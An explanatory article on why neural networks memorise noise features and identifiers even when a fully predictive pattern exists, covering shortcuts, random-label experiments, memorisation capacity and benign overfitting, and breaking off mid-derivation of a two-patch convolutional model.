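# How neural networks memorise noise that identifies single examples when a fully predictive pattern is available

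## What are noise features, identifiers and shortcuts?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets the parameters so that the network gives the right answers on a collection of examples, and usually more than one setting will do this. The parameters may encode a pattern shared by all members of a class, or they may encode details peculiar to single examples, such as the grain of one photograph or the account number in one customer's record, along with the answer for each example. These details don't help with a new photograph or a new customer, but networks sometimes store them even when the shared pattern would be enough to get every answer right.

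### Training and testing a classifier

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes classification as the most basic type of machine learning problem. Each example pairs an input with a label that names its class. CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, contains 60,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels, each in one of ten classes such as cats, trucks and ships. To a computer, an image is a list of numbers, the colour values of its pixels. A feature is any part of that list, or anything that can be computed from it.

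Take the case of two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. The network turns an input x into a score f(x), and the sign of the score is its prediction. The product y·f(x) is the margin. It is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong. (If a network has a separate score for each label, the margin is the score for the correct label minus the score for the wrong one, which comes to the same thing.)

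The training loss combines the margins into a single number, which training reduces. For two classes, it is usually the log-loss, log(1 + exp(−margin)), averaged over the training examples. An example with margin −1 has a loss of 1.31, one with margin 0 has 0.69, one with margin 1 has 0.31, and one with margin 10 has less than 0.0001. Gradient descent lowers the loss by computing which direction of change in each parameter would reduce it, moving all the parameters a little in that direction, and repeating, often many thousands of times. The loss depends only on the margins, not on how the network arrived at the scores.

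People want a trained network to be accurate on inputs outside the training set. Sterkenburg and colleagues call the share of training examples the network gets wrong the empirical error, the probability that it gets a fresh example wrong the true risk, and the difference between the two the generalisation gap. Nobody can compute the true risk directly, so developers estimate it by testing the network on labelled examples held back from training. These usually come from the same shuffled collection as the training examples, so any peculiarity of the collection appears in both the training set and the test set.

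### Cows and camels

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) describes a hypothetical network trained to tell cows from camels. In the training pictures, most cows are in green pastures and most camels are in deserts. The network does well in training but fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches, because it has learned to classify the landscape instead of the animal.

The observation behind the thought experiment is real, and comes from tests of a commercial image tagger on photographs of cows in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018). The tagger labelled a photograph taken on an Alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but not "cow". The paper contains no cow-and-camel experiment, although later papers sometimes cite it for one. Beery and colleagues trained their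 own classifiers on camera-trap photographs of wild animals in the American Southwest, and their error rose from 19% at camera locations in the training set to 41% at new locations.

Suppose every picture shows either a cow or a camel, clearly enough to recognise. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) divides such a picture into the pixels of the animal, the pixels of the background, and irrelevant pixels that vary from one picture to the next.

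The animal is the core feature, a part of the input that predicts the label for every example, in training and afterwards. Other papers call it the invariant or stable feature. The background is a shortcut, or spurious feature, which agrees with the label on most training examples but not reliably elsewhere. In this example, it agrees in 90% of the training pictures, a figure that several simulations in this literature use. The remaining 10%, the cows on sand and the camels on grass, are exceptions, or minority examples, for which the shortcut predicts the wrong label.

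The leftover pixels are noise features, which vary from example to example and are unrelated to the label. They might show sensor grain, a stray twig or the shape of a cloud. One noisy pixel rarely singles out a picture, because many other pictures have the same value in the same place, but a few dozen that vary independently almost certainly do. Together they form an identifier, which is any feature or combination of features that singles out one example or one source of examples. A customer number is an identifier on its own.

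### Three rules for the same labels

The table below lists five training pictures and two new ones. In each, three digits stand in for the thousands of noise pixels a real picture would have.

| Picture | Animal | Background | Noise | Label | Animal rule | Lookup rule | Background rule with exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | cow | grass | 7 2 9 | cow | cow | cow | cow |
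| Training 2 | cow | grass | 1 8 4 | cow | cow | cow | cow |
| Training 3 | camel | sand | 6 6 0 | camel | camel | camel | camel |
| Training 4 | camel | sand | 3 9 5 | camel | camel | camel | camel |
| Training 5 | cow | sand | 8 1 2 | cow | cow | cow | cow (from its noise) |
| New 1 | cow | grass | 2 5 7 | cow | cow | no entry | cow |
| New 2 | cow | sand | 9 0 3 | cow | cow | no entry | camel |

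The animal rule uses only the core feature. The lookup rule ignores both animal and background and pairs each noise pattern with a label, such as 7 2 9 with cow and 6 6 0 with camel. The background rule gives cow for grass and camel for sand, except that it gives cow for sand with the noise pattern 8 1 2.

A network's weights can have the same effect as a literal list. Suppose the animal is coded as +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, the background is coded as +1 for grass and −1 for sand, and the score is a weighted sum of animal, background and noise pixels. With a weight of 1 on the animal and 0 on everything else, all five training pictures have margin 1. With a weight of 1 on the background instead, pictures 1 to 4 have margin 1 and picture 5 has margin −1, so the noise weights must add 2 to the margin of picture 5 without changing the others. In the lookup rule, the noise weights alone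 give every picture a margin of 1. This requires many noise pixels, but with enough of them the weights can fit any labels.

All three sets of weights give a training loss of 0.31, and multiplying every weight by ten brings all three losses below 0.0001. The labels therefore provide no evidence for one rule over another. More generally, Sterkenburg and colleagues note that for any training set, there are always classifiers that fit it perfectly but disagree about unseen inputs. Which one training produces depends on something other than the fit.

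New pictures do separate the rules, though how well depends on the pictures. The lookup rule has no entry for an unfamiliar noise pattern. A real network would still produce some score, but one unrelated to the label, and so right about half the time. For test sets with equal numbers of cows and camels, the expected accuracies follow by arithmetic:

| Rule | Background agrees with animal in 90% of test pictures | In 50% | In 10% |
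|---|---|---|---|
| Animal rule | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Lookup rule | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Background rule with exceptions | 90% | 50% | 10% |

On an ordinary test set, where background and label agree 90% of the time as in training, the lookup rule scores about 50% and the background rule 90%, so only the lookup rule's failure is obvious. At 50% agreement, both rules average about 50%, and telling them apart requires splitting the test pictures into groups. The background rule then scores 100% on cows on grass and 0% on cows on sand, while the lookup rule scores about 50% on both. Partly for this reason, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, judge a model by its worst-group error, the highest error rate in any one combination of label and background.

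### Whether noise counts as a shortcut

The stricter usage of "shortcut", which excludes noise, is worth keeping because noise and shortcuts fail at different points. In a loose sense noise is also a shortcut, because it lowers the training loss without the rule the developers intended, which is much of what people mean by the word.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sorts decision rules by the tests they pass. Rules that rely on overfitting features work on the training images but fail on ordinary test images. Rules that rely on shortcut features pass the ordinary test but fail when conditions change. Rules based on the intended features pass both tests. The paper illustrates shortcut features with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons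 at the top left or bottom right, and the network learned the positions. It did very well on new images with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the shapes moved.

The network could pass the ordinary test by using position because many images shared it. Sand is also common to hundreds of camel pictures, so any weight the network puts on it changes the score of all of them, including those in the test set. The noise pattern 8 1 2 occurs in only one training picture and no test pictures, so learning it doesn't help the network on the test.

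Identifiers of a source fall in between. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital with near-perfect accuracy, for instance from a metal token that appears on one hospital's scans, and it predicted pneumonia largely from that hospital's pneumonia rate. The token is an identifier because it singles out one source. It is also a shortcut in the strict sense, because many scans share it and it keeps working as long as the test scans come from the same hospitals. It is therefore useful to know how many examples carry an identifier.

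### Memorisation, interpolation and overparameterisation

Memorisation means fitting an example's label using features particular to that example. The lookup rule memorises all five training pictures, the background rule memorises picture 5, and the animal rule memorises none. Sagawa and colleagues define memorisation precisely for a linear model. They write the weights on the noise features as a sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by a coefficient, and count an example as memorised when its coefficient exceeds a threshold.

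*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives a different definition, which is the best-known formal one. It takes the probability that the trained model predicts an example's label when the example is in the training set, and subtracts the same probability when the example is left out. The label counts as memorised if the difference is large, say above 0.5. In the table, under the background rule, picture 5 scores 1, because a model trained without it would answer camel, and pictures 1 to 4 score 0. Under the lookup rule, every picture scores about 0.5, because a model trained without it would have to guess, and would be right half the time.

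One can estimate Feldman's measure without knowing which features a network uses, but it can differ from the narrower definition. If the training set has a single camel photographed from above, a network may need to train on that picture to label it correctly. The score will then be high, even though the network may have learned a real feature of camels seen from above. If a network learns to recognise the animal and also puts weight on a picture's noise, the score will be 0, because the network would have classified the picture correctly without training on it. Researchers who study language models mostly use "memorisation" in another sense, to mean that a model reproduces passages of its training text, as in *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025).

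Interpolation means fitting every training label exactly. It is not a fault in itself, since the animal rule also interpolates. The word "overfitting" implies poor results on new data, so Sterkenburg and colleagues prefer the term "benign interpolation" when a perfect fit does not harm those results.

A network is overparameterised when it has enough parameters to fit its training set perfectly, even with arbitrary labels. Usage varies slightly. Feldman means a model with many more parameters than data points, and Sagawa and colleagues mean one well past the size at which training error reaches zero. The standard demonstration that networks can fit arbitrary labels comes from Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones, and a network with about 1.65 million parameters still reached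 100% accuracy on the training images.

### Why store noise at all?

A network that can fit random labels has the capacity for the lookup rule, but this does not explain why training would produce anything close to that rule when the animal is enough to predict every label. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, point out that older explanations of shortcut use do not cover this case. One applies when the core feature is only partly informative (blurred animals, say), so that the background adds information. Another applies when the shortcut also predicts every label and is simpler to learn. Here the animal is fully predictive, a straight boundary is enough to use it, and the background is wrong on the exceptions.

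Without noise pixels, a linear model would learn the animal rule. Gradient descent on the log-loss drives the model towards the max-margin solution, which is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. If a is the weight on the animal and b is the weight on the background, ordinary pictures require a + b ≥ 1 and exceptions require a − b ≥ 1. The shortest weight vector that satisfies both has a = 1 and b = 0, so the model ignores the background.

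Noise pixels change how well a model generalises. *Don't blame Dataset Shift!* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports a linear model that fitted all its training examples and had a perfectly predictive core feature available, but still scored below 40% once the shortcut's relation to the label flipped. The model had 300 inputs and 1,000 training examples, so it was not overparameterised. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) restates the common explanation that the model uses the shortcut to classify most examples correctly early in training, has little pressure left to learn the core feature, and overfits the examples the shortcut gets wrong.

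The number of examples a model has to memorise cannot be all that determines which rule it learns. The size of the weights each rule needs must matter too. Sagawa and colleagues hypothesise that overparameterised models tend to memorise as few examples as possible. In their simulations the core feature was noisy, so a model relying on it had to memorise much of the training set, while a model relying on the shortcut had to memorise less. In the cow-and-camel table, the animal rule requires no memorisation, so under this hypothesis a model should learn it. The model that Puli and colleagues trained could also have learned a rule that required no memorisation, but it did not.

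## How can noise alone fit the labels, and why does the fit fail on new examples?

The lookup rule for the cows and camels works only if there are enough noise pixels for a weighted sum of them to fit any labels. Such a sum can exist because of how random vectors behave in many dimensions.

### Noise patterns as addresses

The noise in one picture is a vector ξ (xi) of d numbers, each drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. A noise vector's inner product with itself, which is its squared length, is a sum of d squares that average 1, so it is about d. The inner product of two independent noise vectors has mean 0 and standard deviation √d, because the positive and negative products mostly cancel.

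With d = 10,000, a noise vector therefore has an inner product of about 10,000 with itself and about 100, positive or negative, with any other. Two such vectors are on average half a degree from perpendicular, compared with 33 degrees for two random directions in three-dimensional space. In their textbook *Mathematics of Data Science*, Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) describe two random vectors in high dimensions as "almost always almost orthogonal", where orthogonal means perpendicular. An exercise in the book extends this to every pair in a set of n vectors. For 100 vectors in 10,000 dimensions, by its bound, all 4,950 pairs are within about 3.3 degrees of perpendicular, with a chance of failure that shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

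Training can raise the margin of picture 5 with little effect on other pictures by changing the weights along that picture's noise vector, ξ₅. For example, multiplying ξ₅ by the picture's label, dividing by 10,000 and adding the result to the weights raises the margin by 1, but changes the score of any other picture by only about 0.01.

High-dimensional noise can identify a great many examples individually. *The unreasonable effectiveness of small neural ensembles in high-dimensional brain* (2018) describes theorems showing that, with high probability, a flat boundary can separate each point in a random set from all the others, even if the number of points grows exponentially with the dimension. A threshold on an inner product is enough to separate them.

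### How many labels can noise fit?

Fitting the labels of a whole set is harder than singling out one picture, because the same weights must work for every picture. Suppose the noise alone must give each of n pictures a score equal to its label, +1 or −1. That makes n equations, one per picture, in d unknowns, one per weight. If n is at most d and no noise vector is a linear combination of the others (random ones practically never are), the equations have a solution for every possible set of labels. If n is smaller than d, there are infinitely many solutions.

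Zhang and colleagues work out which solution gradient descent reaches in a linear model. Each update adds a multiple of a training input to the weights, so weights that start at zero remain a sum of training inputs, each with its own coefficient. Only one such sum fits all the labels exactly, and it is also the shortest weight vector that does so. Its coefficients depend only on the labels and the inner products between the inputs. For 100 noise vectors in 10,000 dimensions, each vector's inner product with itself is much larger than its inner products with the others, so the fitted weights are roughly the sum of the noise vectors, each multiplied by its label and divided by 10,000.

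Having no more examples than dimensions guarantees a fit, but a fit is also possible with more, because a classifier only has to get the sign of each score right. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) cites a theorem of Ludwig Schläfli that counts the labellings a linear rule can produce. For n points in general position in d dimensions, there are 2·[C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1)], where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. Four points in a plane have 16 possible labellings, and a line through the origin can produce 8 of them. The share of labellings a linear rule can produce is 100% up to n = d and half at n = 2d, and in high dimensions it drops steeply around n = 2d. With d = 10,000, a linear rule can fit almost any random labelling of 19,000 noise vectors and almost none of 21,000.

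A network with one hidden layer can fit any labels using very few inputs, because it needs only one number that differs between examples. Zhang and colleagues prove that 2n + d weights are enough to give n examples, each with d inputs, any outputs. In their construction, every hidden unit computes the same weighted sum of the inputs, which places the examples at different points along a line. Each unit has its own threshold, just below one of these points, and outputs zero for all examples below that threshold. One can then set the output weight of the lowest unit to get the lowest example right, set the next unit's weight to correct the next example without changing the first, and so on up the line. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with 3,072 numbers each, this takes about 103,000 weights. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them.

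### A worked example

The counts above leave out the core feature. *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies inputs that contain both a core vector and noise. A classifier that relied on the noise alone would do no better than chance on new data, but a trained classifier usually learns some of both. School algebra is enough to show how the two add up in a simplified case.

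Let every input be x = y·μ + ξ, where the label y is +1 or −1. The core vector μ is the same for all examples and has squared length s. The noise ξ is drawn anew for each example and has variance 1 in each of d directions, all perpendicular to μ. The core feature is fully predictive because a rule with weights μ gives every example, whether in the training set or new, a margin of exactly s.

For the weights, take the average of label times input over the n training examples. The first step of gradient descent on the log-loss, starting from zero, goes in exactly this direction. Since y times y is 1, label times input equals μ + y·ξ, and the average is

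w = μ + (1/n)·(y₁ξ₁ + y₂ξ₂ + … + yₙξₙ).

The core vector keeps its full strength because every example contributes the same copy of it. Each noise vector is also present, at 1/n of its strength.

The margin of a training example, say the first, has three parts. The core contributes s. The weights contain a copy of the example's own noise, ξ₁, which contributes the squared length of ξ₁ divided by n, or about d/n. The other n − 1 noise vectors contribute small inner products with random signs, whose sum has mean 0 and standard deviation of about √(d/n). The mean training margin is therefore s + d/n.

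The weights contain no copy of a new example's noise, so the d/n term disappears from its margin. The margin then has mean s and standard deviation √(d/n), and the test accuracy is the probability that a normal variable with that mean and standard deviation is positive. The results below are for d = 10,000.

| Core strength s | Examples n | Core's part of mean training margin | Noise's part | Spread of test margin | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
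|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100 | 30 | 100 | 10 | 100% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 100 | 3 | 100 | 10 | 100% | 62% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3 | 10 | 3.2 | 100% | 83% |
| 3 | 10,000 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 99.997% | 99.9% |

In the first row, noise supplies 100 of the 130 units of training margin, yet the classifier still gets 99.9% of new examples right. The stored noise adds 100 to the margin of the example it came from but shifts a new example by only about 10 in either direction, which is rarely enough to overturn a core contribution of 30. With s = 3, the same shifts overturn the core contribution 38% of the time. Noise supplies most of the training margin whenever s is below d/n, here 100, but it greatly reduces accuracy on new examples only when s is not much larger than √(d/n), here 10. Between those two values, a classifier can memorise heavily with little loss of accuracy on new examples, so the share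 of the training margin that comes from noise is not a reliable measure of the harm it does.

In the second row, the harmful case, training accuracy is perfect and a perfect rule was available, yet the classifier does only somewhat better than chance on new examples. It did learn the core feature, since the weights contain μ at the same full strength in all four rows, and deleting the noise part of the weights would bring test accuracy to 100%. Test accuracy is low because μ has a length of only 1.7 when s = 3, while the noise vector in each input has a length of about 100 and the leftover noise in the weights has a length of 10.

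More data helps because each new example adds another copy of the core and a different noise vector. The spread of the test margin falls to 3.2 at n = 1,000 and to 1 at n = 10,000, while the core's part stays at 3. The memorised part of the training margin shrinks even faster, from 100 to 1. By then the spread would also begin to cause errors on the training set, misclassifying about one example in 30,000.

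Real training goes on for many steps and doesn't stop at an average, but Frei, Vardi and colleagues proved in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions* (2023) that it can still end up close to one. When the training inputs are nearly orthogonal, the max-margin linear classifier is a sum of label times input in which all coefficients are positive and similar in size. A certain kind of two-layer network has a decision boundary of the same form, even though it could in principle have a curved one. For inputs of equal length in the linear case, the theorem requires the squared length to be at least 3n times the largest inner product between two inputs. With 100 examples, that would take over a million noise dimensions, so the theorem does not cover the numbers in the table. The average is still a fair approximation at n = 100, but a much looser one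 at n = 10,000, where there are as many examples as noise dimensions. The next section covers the thresholds in proofs about fully trained networks.

The calculation also assumes that no noise vector from the training data appears again in the test data. A customer number may well appear in both, and that case has to be analysed separately.

### Reversing the noise

In the first row of the table, reversing the noise in a training example, by replacing ξ with −ξ and leaving the core and the label alone, lowers the example's margin from about 130 to about 30 − 100 = −70. If the noise is reversed in every training example, the classifier gets all of them wrong, even though it gets 99.9% of new examples right.

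Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) used this effect in a proof in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, with almost the same model. The core contributes 4 to each training margin and the noise about 32, so reversing the noise makes the classifier wrong on every training example. The reversed training set is just as likely to occur as the original because the noise is symmetric. Uniform convergence, a standard method for guaranteeing accuracy on new data, requires the error on a sample to be close to the true error for all the classifiers training might produce, on all but a small fraction of possible samples. That requirement isn't met here because each classifier has a reversed training set on which its error is 100%.

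Nagarajan and Kolter found the same thing in a network whose inputs had no separate noise part. The inputs were points in 1,000 dimensions on two spheres with the same centre. One class lay on the sphere of radius 1 and the other on the sphere of radius 1.1. A two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units learned the task, and its test error fell steadily as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. They then moved every training point straight across to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network got all of these points wrong. Its decision boundary lay between the spheres almost everywhere, but it bulged around each training point far enough to take in the neighbouring point on the other sphere. Fresh random test points would practically never land in one of these bulges.

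### Random labels and random pixels

The random-label experiments of Zhang and colleagues have no core feature, which corresponds to s = 0 in the worked example. A network can therefore fit the training labels only by using details of the individual images. The table shows results for four networks on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10% accuracy. All four trained without any of the usual measures against overfitting.

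| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 9.8% | 85.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.8% | 9.9% | 76.1% |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 10.5% | 52.4% |
| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 99.3% | 10.6% | 50.5% |

Zhang and colleagues didn't have to adjust the training settings for the random labels, and training took only a small constant factor longer. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.2% of the random labels and scored 0.11% on test images, where guessing gives 0.1%. The same network, trained the same way on true labels, scored 59.8% on test images.

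Zhang and colleagues also destroyed the images, either by shuffling the pixels of each image in a different order or by replacing the images with random numbers. The networks fitted these as well, and began to do so sooner than for natural images with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that random images are further apart from one another than photographs of the same kind of object, which makes it easier to give them arbitrary labels. Noise identifies a photograph less distinctly, because two photographs of ships on blue water have a large inner product, and neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be alike, so a natural image has far fewer independent noise dimensions than pixels.

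When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted the training set perfectly, and test error rose gradually towards 90% as the share of random labels grew. So a network can memorise random labels for some images and still use the real pattern for others.

These results ruled out an explanation many people had found natural, that networks do well on new data because they can in effect express only simple rules and so can't memorise. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out in their recent review that if this were true, classical theory would predict a small gap between training and test error. Random labels force the test error up, so the training error would have to be high too, but it was close to zero in the same networks that are accurate when the labels are true.

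### Twenty networks with the same random labels

A test accuracy of 10% doesn't show how a memorising network labels a new image. It might, for instance, copy the label of the most similar training image. With random training labels, the copied label would be right only by chance, but any two networks that measured similarity in the same way would still choose the same one. Attri and Guth tested for such agreement in *Memorization in image classification* (October 2026).

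Attri and Guth trained 20 convolutional networks in each of three conditions on the full CIFAR-10 training set. One condition used the original images and labels, one kept the images but gave each a fixed random label, and one replaced the images with random pixels. Each network had three convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters all over the image, and a hidden layer of 1,024 units. Within a condition, the networks differed only in their random starting weights. After each epoch, or pass through the training set, Attri and Guth recorded the probabilities that every network gave to the ten classes, for training and test images.

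The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures disagreement among the 20 networks. It equals the uncertainty of their averaged prediction minus the average uncertainty of their individual predictions. It is zero when all the networks give the same probabilities, and highest when each network is certain of its answer but the answers are spread evenly over the classes.

With true labels, disagreement between the networks stayed low on both training and test images. With random labels, disagreement rose for a while in the middle of training, then fell almost to zero on the training images because the networks had all fitted the same labels. On the test images, the networks grew more confident and disagreed more, while their accuracy stayed near 10%. With random pixels, the difference in disagreement between training and test images was even larger.

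Attri and Guth compared the disagreement with what 20 equally confident networks would show if each picked its answers randomly and independently. On test inputs, the random-pixel networks came close to this level. The random-label networks stayed below it, which could mean that natural images lead different networks towards some of the same answers. However, Attri and Guth also mention further experiments, without showing the results, in which the predicted label for a test image was uniformly distributed across different starting weights, which counts against this explanation. They present the comparison as a description, not a statistical test, so the gap only hints that the networks share some answers.

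This disagreement doesn't arise in the worked example, because its weights depend only on the data, so two runs on the same examples give the same classifier. The difference is partly due to the starting weights. In a linear model, gradient descent changes the weights only along the training inputs, so if the weights start at random values instead of zero, they keep those values in every other direction. When d is much larger than n, a new noise vector lies almost entirely in those other directions, so its score depends partly on starting values that training never changed. In a network with hidden layers, the starting weights also affect which features the network builds. Such a network can also fit the training set in many ways, and random labels give no reason to favour one of them on new images.

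The finding rules out the idea that all the networks give an image the label of its nearest training image using the same measure of similarity. Each network might still do this using its own measure.

### How large a network has to be

Attri and Guth also tested how large a network must be to memorise a given number of examples. They used nested subsets of CIFAR-10, from 3,125 images up to all 50,000, and eight network widths, the widest 128 times the narrowest. Combining these with the three conditions and two ways of setting the batch size (the number of examples in each update) gave 240 training runs. Each run stopped when it reached 100% training accuracy, or after 100 epochs.

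Networks of many widths could fit the true labels. Fitting random labels required wider networks as the number of images grew, and fitting random pixels required the widest. When width was plotted against the number of images on logarithmic scales, the boundary between success and failure was roughly a straight line. With a fixed batch size, its slope was 0.2 to 0.4 for true labels, about 0.4 for random labels and 0.5 to 0.7 for random pixels. A slope of 0.4 means that fitting twice as many images takes a network about 1.3 times as wide.

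Most of a network's parameters connect one layer to the next, so their number grows with the square of the width. A slope of 0.5 therefore means that the number of parameters has to grow in proportion to the number of examples. Random labels give slopes slightly below 0.5, and random pixels give slopes at or above it. We would expect proportional growth if each parameter could store a fixed amount of information about arbitrary labels.

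Schläfli's count implies that a linear rule can store about two random two-class labels per weight, or two bits. Other researchers have measured the capacity of neural networks directly. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on random labels. Their capacity grew about linearly with their size, at 0.78 bits per parameter. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained language models on random strings and found a limit of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the added precision was not used for storage.

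The three figures come from different tasks and models, so they are not strictly comparable, but they give a sense of scale for the older result. A random choice among ten classes carries 3.3 bits, so the random labels for all of CIFAR-10 carry about 166,000 bits. The small Inception network that fitted them needed to store only 0.1 bits per parameter.

### Presentations per example

Attri and Guth found that networks of the width they used in the agreement test needed fewer epochs to fit the labels as the training set grew. The network processes each example once per epoch, so it was fitting each label after fewer presentations of that example. This is expected for true labels, where each image helps the network fit the others, but it also happened with random labels and with random pixels, where one example carries no information about the label of another. A network that stored each example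 separately should need the same number of presentations per example, however many examples there were.

The formula a + b/n summarises how many epochs the network needed to reach 95% training accuracy on n examples. With a fixed batch size, b was between 72,000 and 78,000 in all three conditions. The constant a, which the number of epochs approaches as n grows, was about 10 for true labels, 35 for random labels and 29 for random pixels. By this formula, random labels take about 59 epochs with 3,125 images and about 36 with 50,000.

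The batch size complicates the result because, with a fixed batch of 108 examples, a larger training set means more updates per epoch, from 29 for the smallest set to 463 for the largest. Attri and Guth therefore repeated the runs, increasing the batch size and learning rate (the size of each step) in proportion to the training set, which kept the number of updates per epoch about the same. For random labels, the number of presentations still fell, though training took slightly longer. For random pixels, the benefit disappeared in the larger sets, and with 12,500 images or more the networks did not finish memorising within 100 epochs. They ran each combination of settings only once, and some of the random-pixel runs were erratic.

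Attri and Guth leave the cause open. One fairly ordinary explanation that fits their formula is that training has a fixed start-up period. With 108 examples per update, the b/n term comes to about 700 updates, whatever the size of the training set. A network may need roughly that many updates to get from its random starting weights to a state where it can fit anything, and these updates take fewer epochs when the training set is larger. The value of b is nearly equal across three very different tasks, which fits this idea. So does the fall for random labels in the repeated runs, because those runs took larger steps instead of more steps, and the total step size per epoch still grew with the training set. If this is right, examples with unrelated labels don't help one another beyond sharing the start-up period. After that, a random label needs about 35 presentations however many others there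 are, much as we would expect if each label were stored separately.

An older result suggests the opposite. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) measured how many epochs networks took to reach 100% training accuracy on sets of different sizes, with varying shares of the inputs replaced by noise. The number rose with the size of the set, and much more steeply when there was noise. Their networks were fully connected with 4,096 hidden units, while Attri and Guth used convolutional ones, and the experiments in the two papers don't establish which difference in the set-up matters. For now, the fall in presentations is best treated as a finding about one kind of network on one dataset.

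### How far a memorising network resembles a lookup table

On the training set, a network that has fitted random labels gives the same answers as a lookup table, but it stores them differently. A table has a separate row for each entry, while the rule in the worked example adds all 100 noise vectors together into a single list of weights. It can still give the right answer because an input's noise matches its own copy far better than it matches the others. But the other vectors slightly disturb each answer, and this disturbance grows relative to the match as n approaches d. A table also has no entry for an unfamiliar input, whereas the networks that Attri and Guth trained gave confident answers to unfamiliar images. Those answers varied with the networks' starting weights, so high confidence doesn't show that a network has recognised anything.

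How independently a network memorises each example seems to depend on the inputs. Arpit and colleagues trained a network for one epoch from 100 different starting points and counted how often it got each of 1,000 examples right. With real data, some examples were consistently easy and others consistently hard. With random inputs, the differences between examples were no larger than chance would produce, as would be expected if the network learned each one separately. Natural images with random labels were in between, which suggests that the networks were still using patterns shared by several images.

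In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) found that training on random labels aligns a network's first-layer weights with the main directions in which the images vary. They proved this for normally distributed inputs and observed it on CIFAR-10. This can speed up later training. A network first trained on 20,000 images with random labels learned 25,000 different images faster than a network starting from scratch, whether the new labels were real or random. The advantage remained after they rescaled the weights to their original size to rule out weight size as the explanation. With a different scale of starting weights and a different number of random classes, the earlier training slowed later learning instead, because the network's later layers had become too specialised to the first set of images.

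## When does gradient descent learn the pattern, and when the noise?

In the averaging example, a fixed formula set the weights, so they contained the core vector at full strength however strong the noise was. But Cao and colleagues proved that a network with hidden units, trained for many steps, can fit every training label through noise and leave the core feature almost unlearned, even though that feature predicts every label and there is no shortcut. They also proved that the same procedure learns the core feature and stores almost no noise when there are enough examples or the core feature is strong enough.

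### The two-patch model

Each input in their model has the same ingredients as in the averaging example, but in two separate patches of d numbers each, placed in random order. One patch is y·μ, the label times the core vector. The other is the noise, ξ, which now has standard deviation σ instead of 1 in every direction perpendicular to μ. As before, μ predicts every label, and if d is larger than n, the number of training examples, the noise alone is also enough to fit the training labels.

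The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the length of μ divided by the typical length of the noise vector, or ‖μ‖/(σ√d). If μ has length 10, σ is 1 and d is 10,000, the SNR is 0.1.

The network has 2m filters. A filter w is a list of d weights, and its response to a patch is the inner product ⟨w, patch⟩. The network passes each response through an activation function φ, which turns negative numbers into zero and raises positive numbers to the power q, where q is greater than 2. Half of the filters count towards the label +1 and half towards −1:

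f(x) = (1/m)·[sum of φ(⟨w, patch⟩) over the positive filters and both patches] − (1/m)·[the same sum over the negative filters].

The filters start at small random values with standard deviation σ₀. Gradient descent on the log-loss adjusts them, using the whole training set at every step. The output weights stay fixed at +1/m and −1/m.

### Splitting a filter into signal and noise

As in a linear model, gradient descent only ever adds multiples of the training vectors to a filter, so a positive filter always has the form

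w = w₀ + γ·μ/‖μ‖² + ρ₁·ξ₁/‖ξ₁‖² + … + ρₙ·ξₙ/‖ξₙ‖²,

where w₀ is its random starting value. Papers in this field call the core feature the signal, so γ is the signal coefficient, and ρ₁ to ρₙ are the noise coefficients, one per training example. Dividing by the squared lengths makes the coefficients easy to read: γ is the amount by which training has changed the filter's response to μ, and ρᵢ is roughly the same for ξᵢ. For a negative filter, the γ term has a minus sign.

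All the coefficients start at zero. With a step size of η, each step changes them as follows:

- γ goes up by (η/nm)·‖μ‖² · Σᵢ gᵢ·φ′(⟨w, yᵢμ⟩)
- ρᵢ goes up or down by (η/nm)·‖ξᵢ‖² · gᵢ·φ′(⟨w, ξᵢ⟩)

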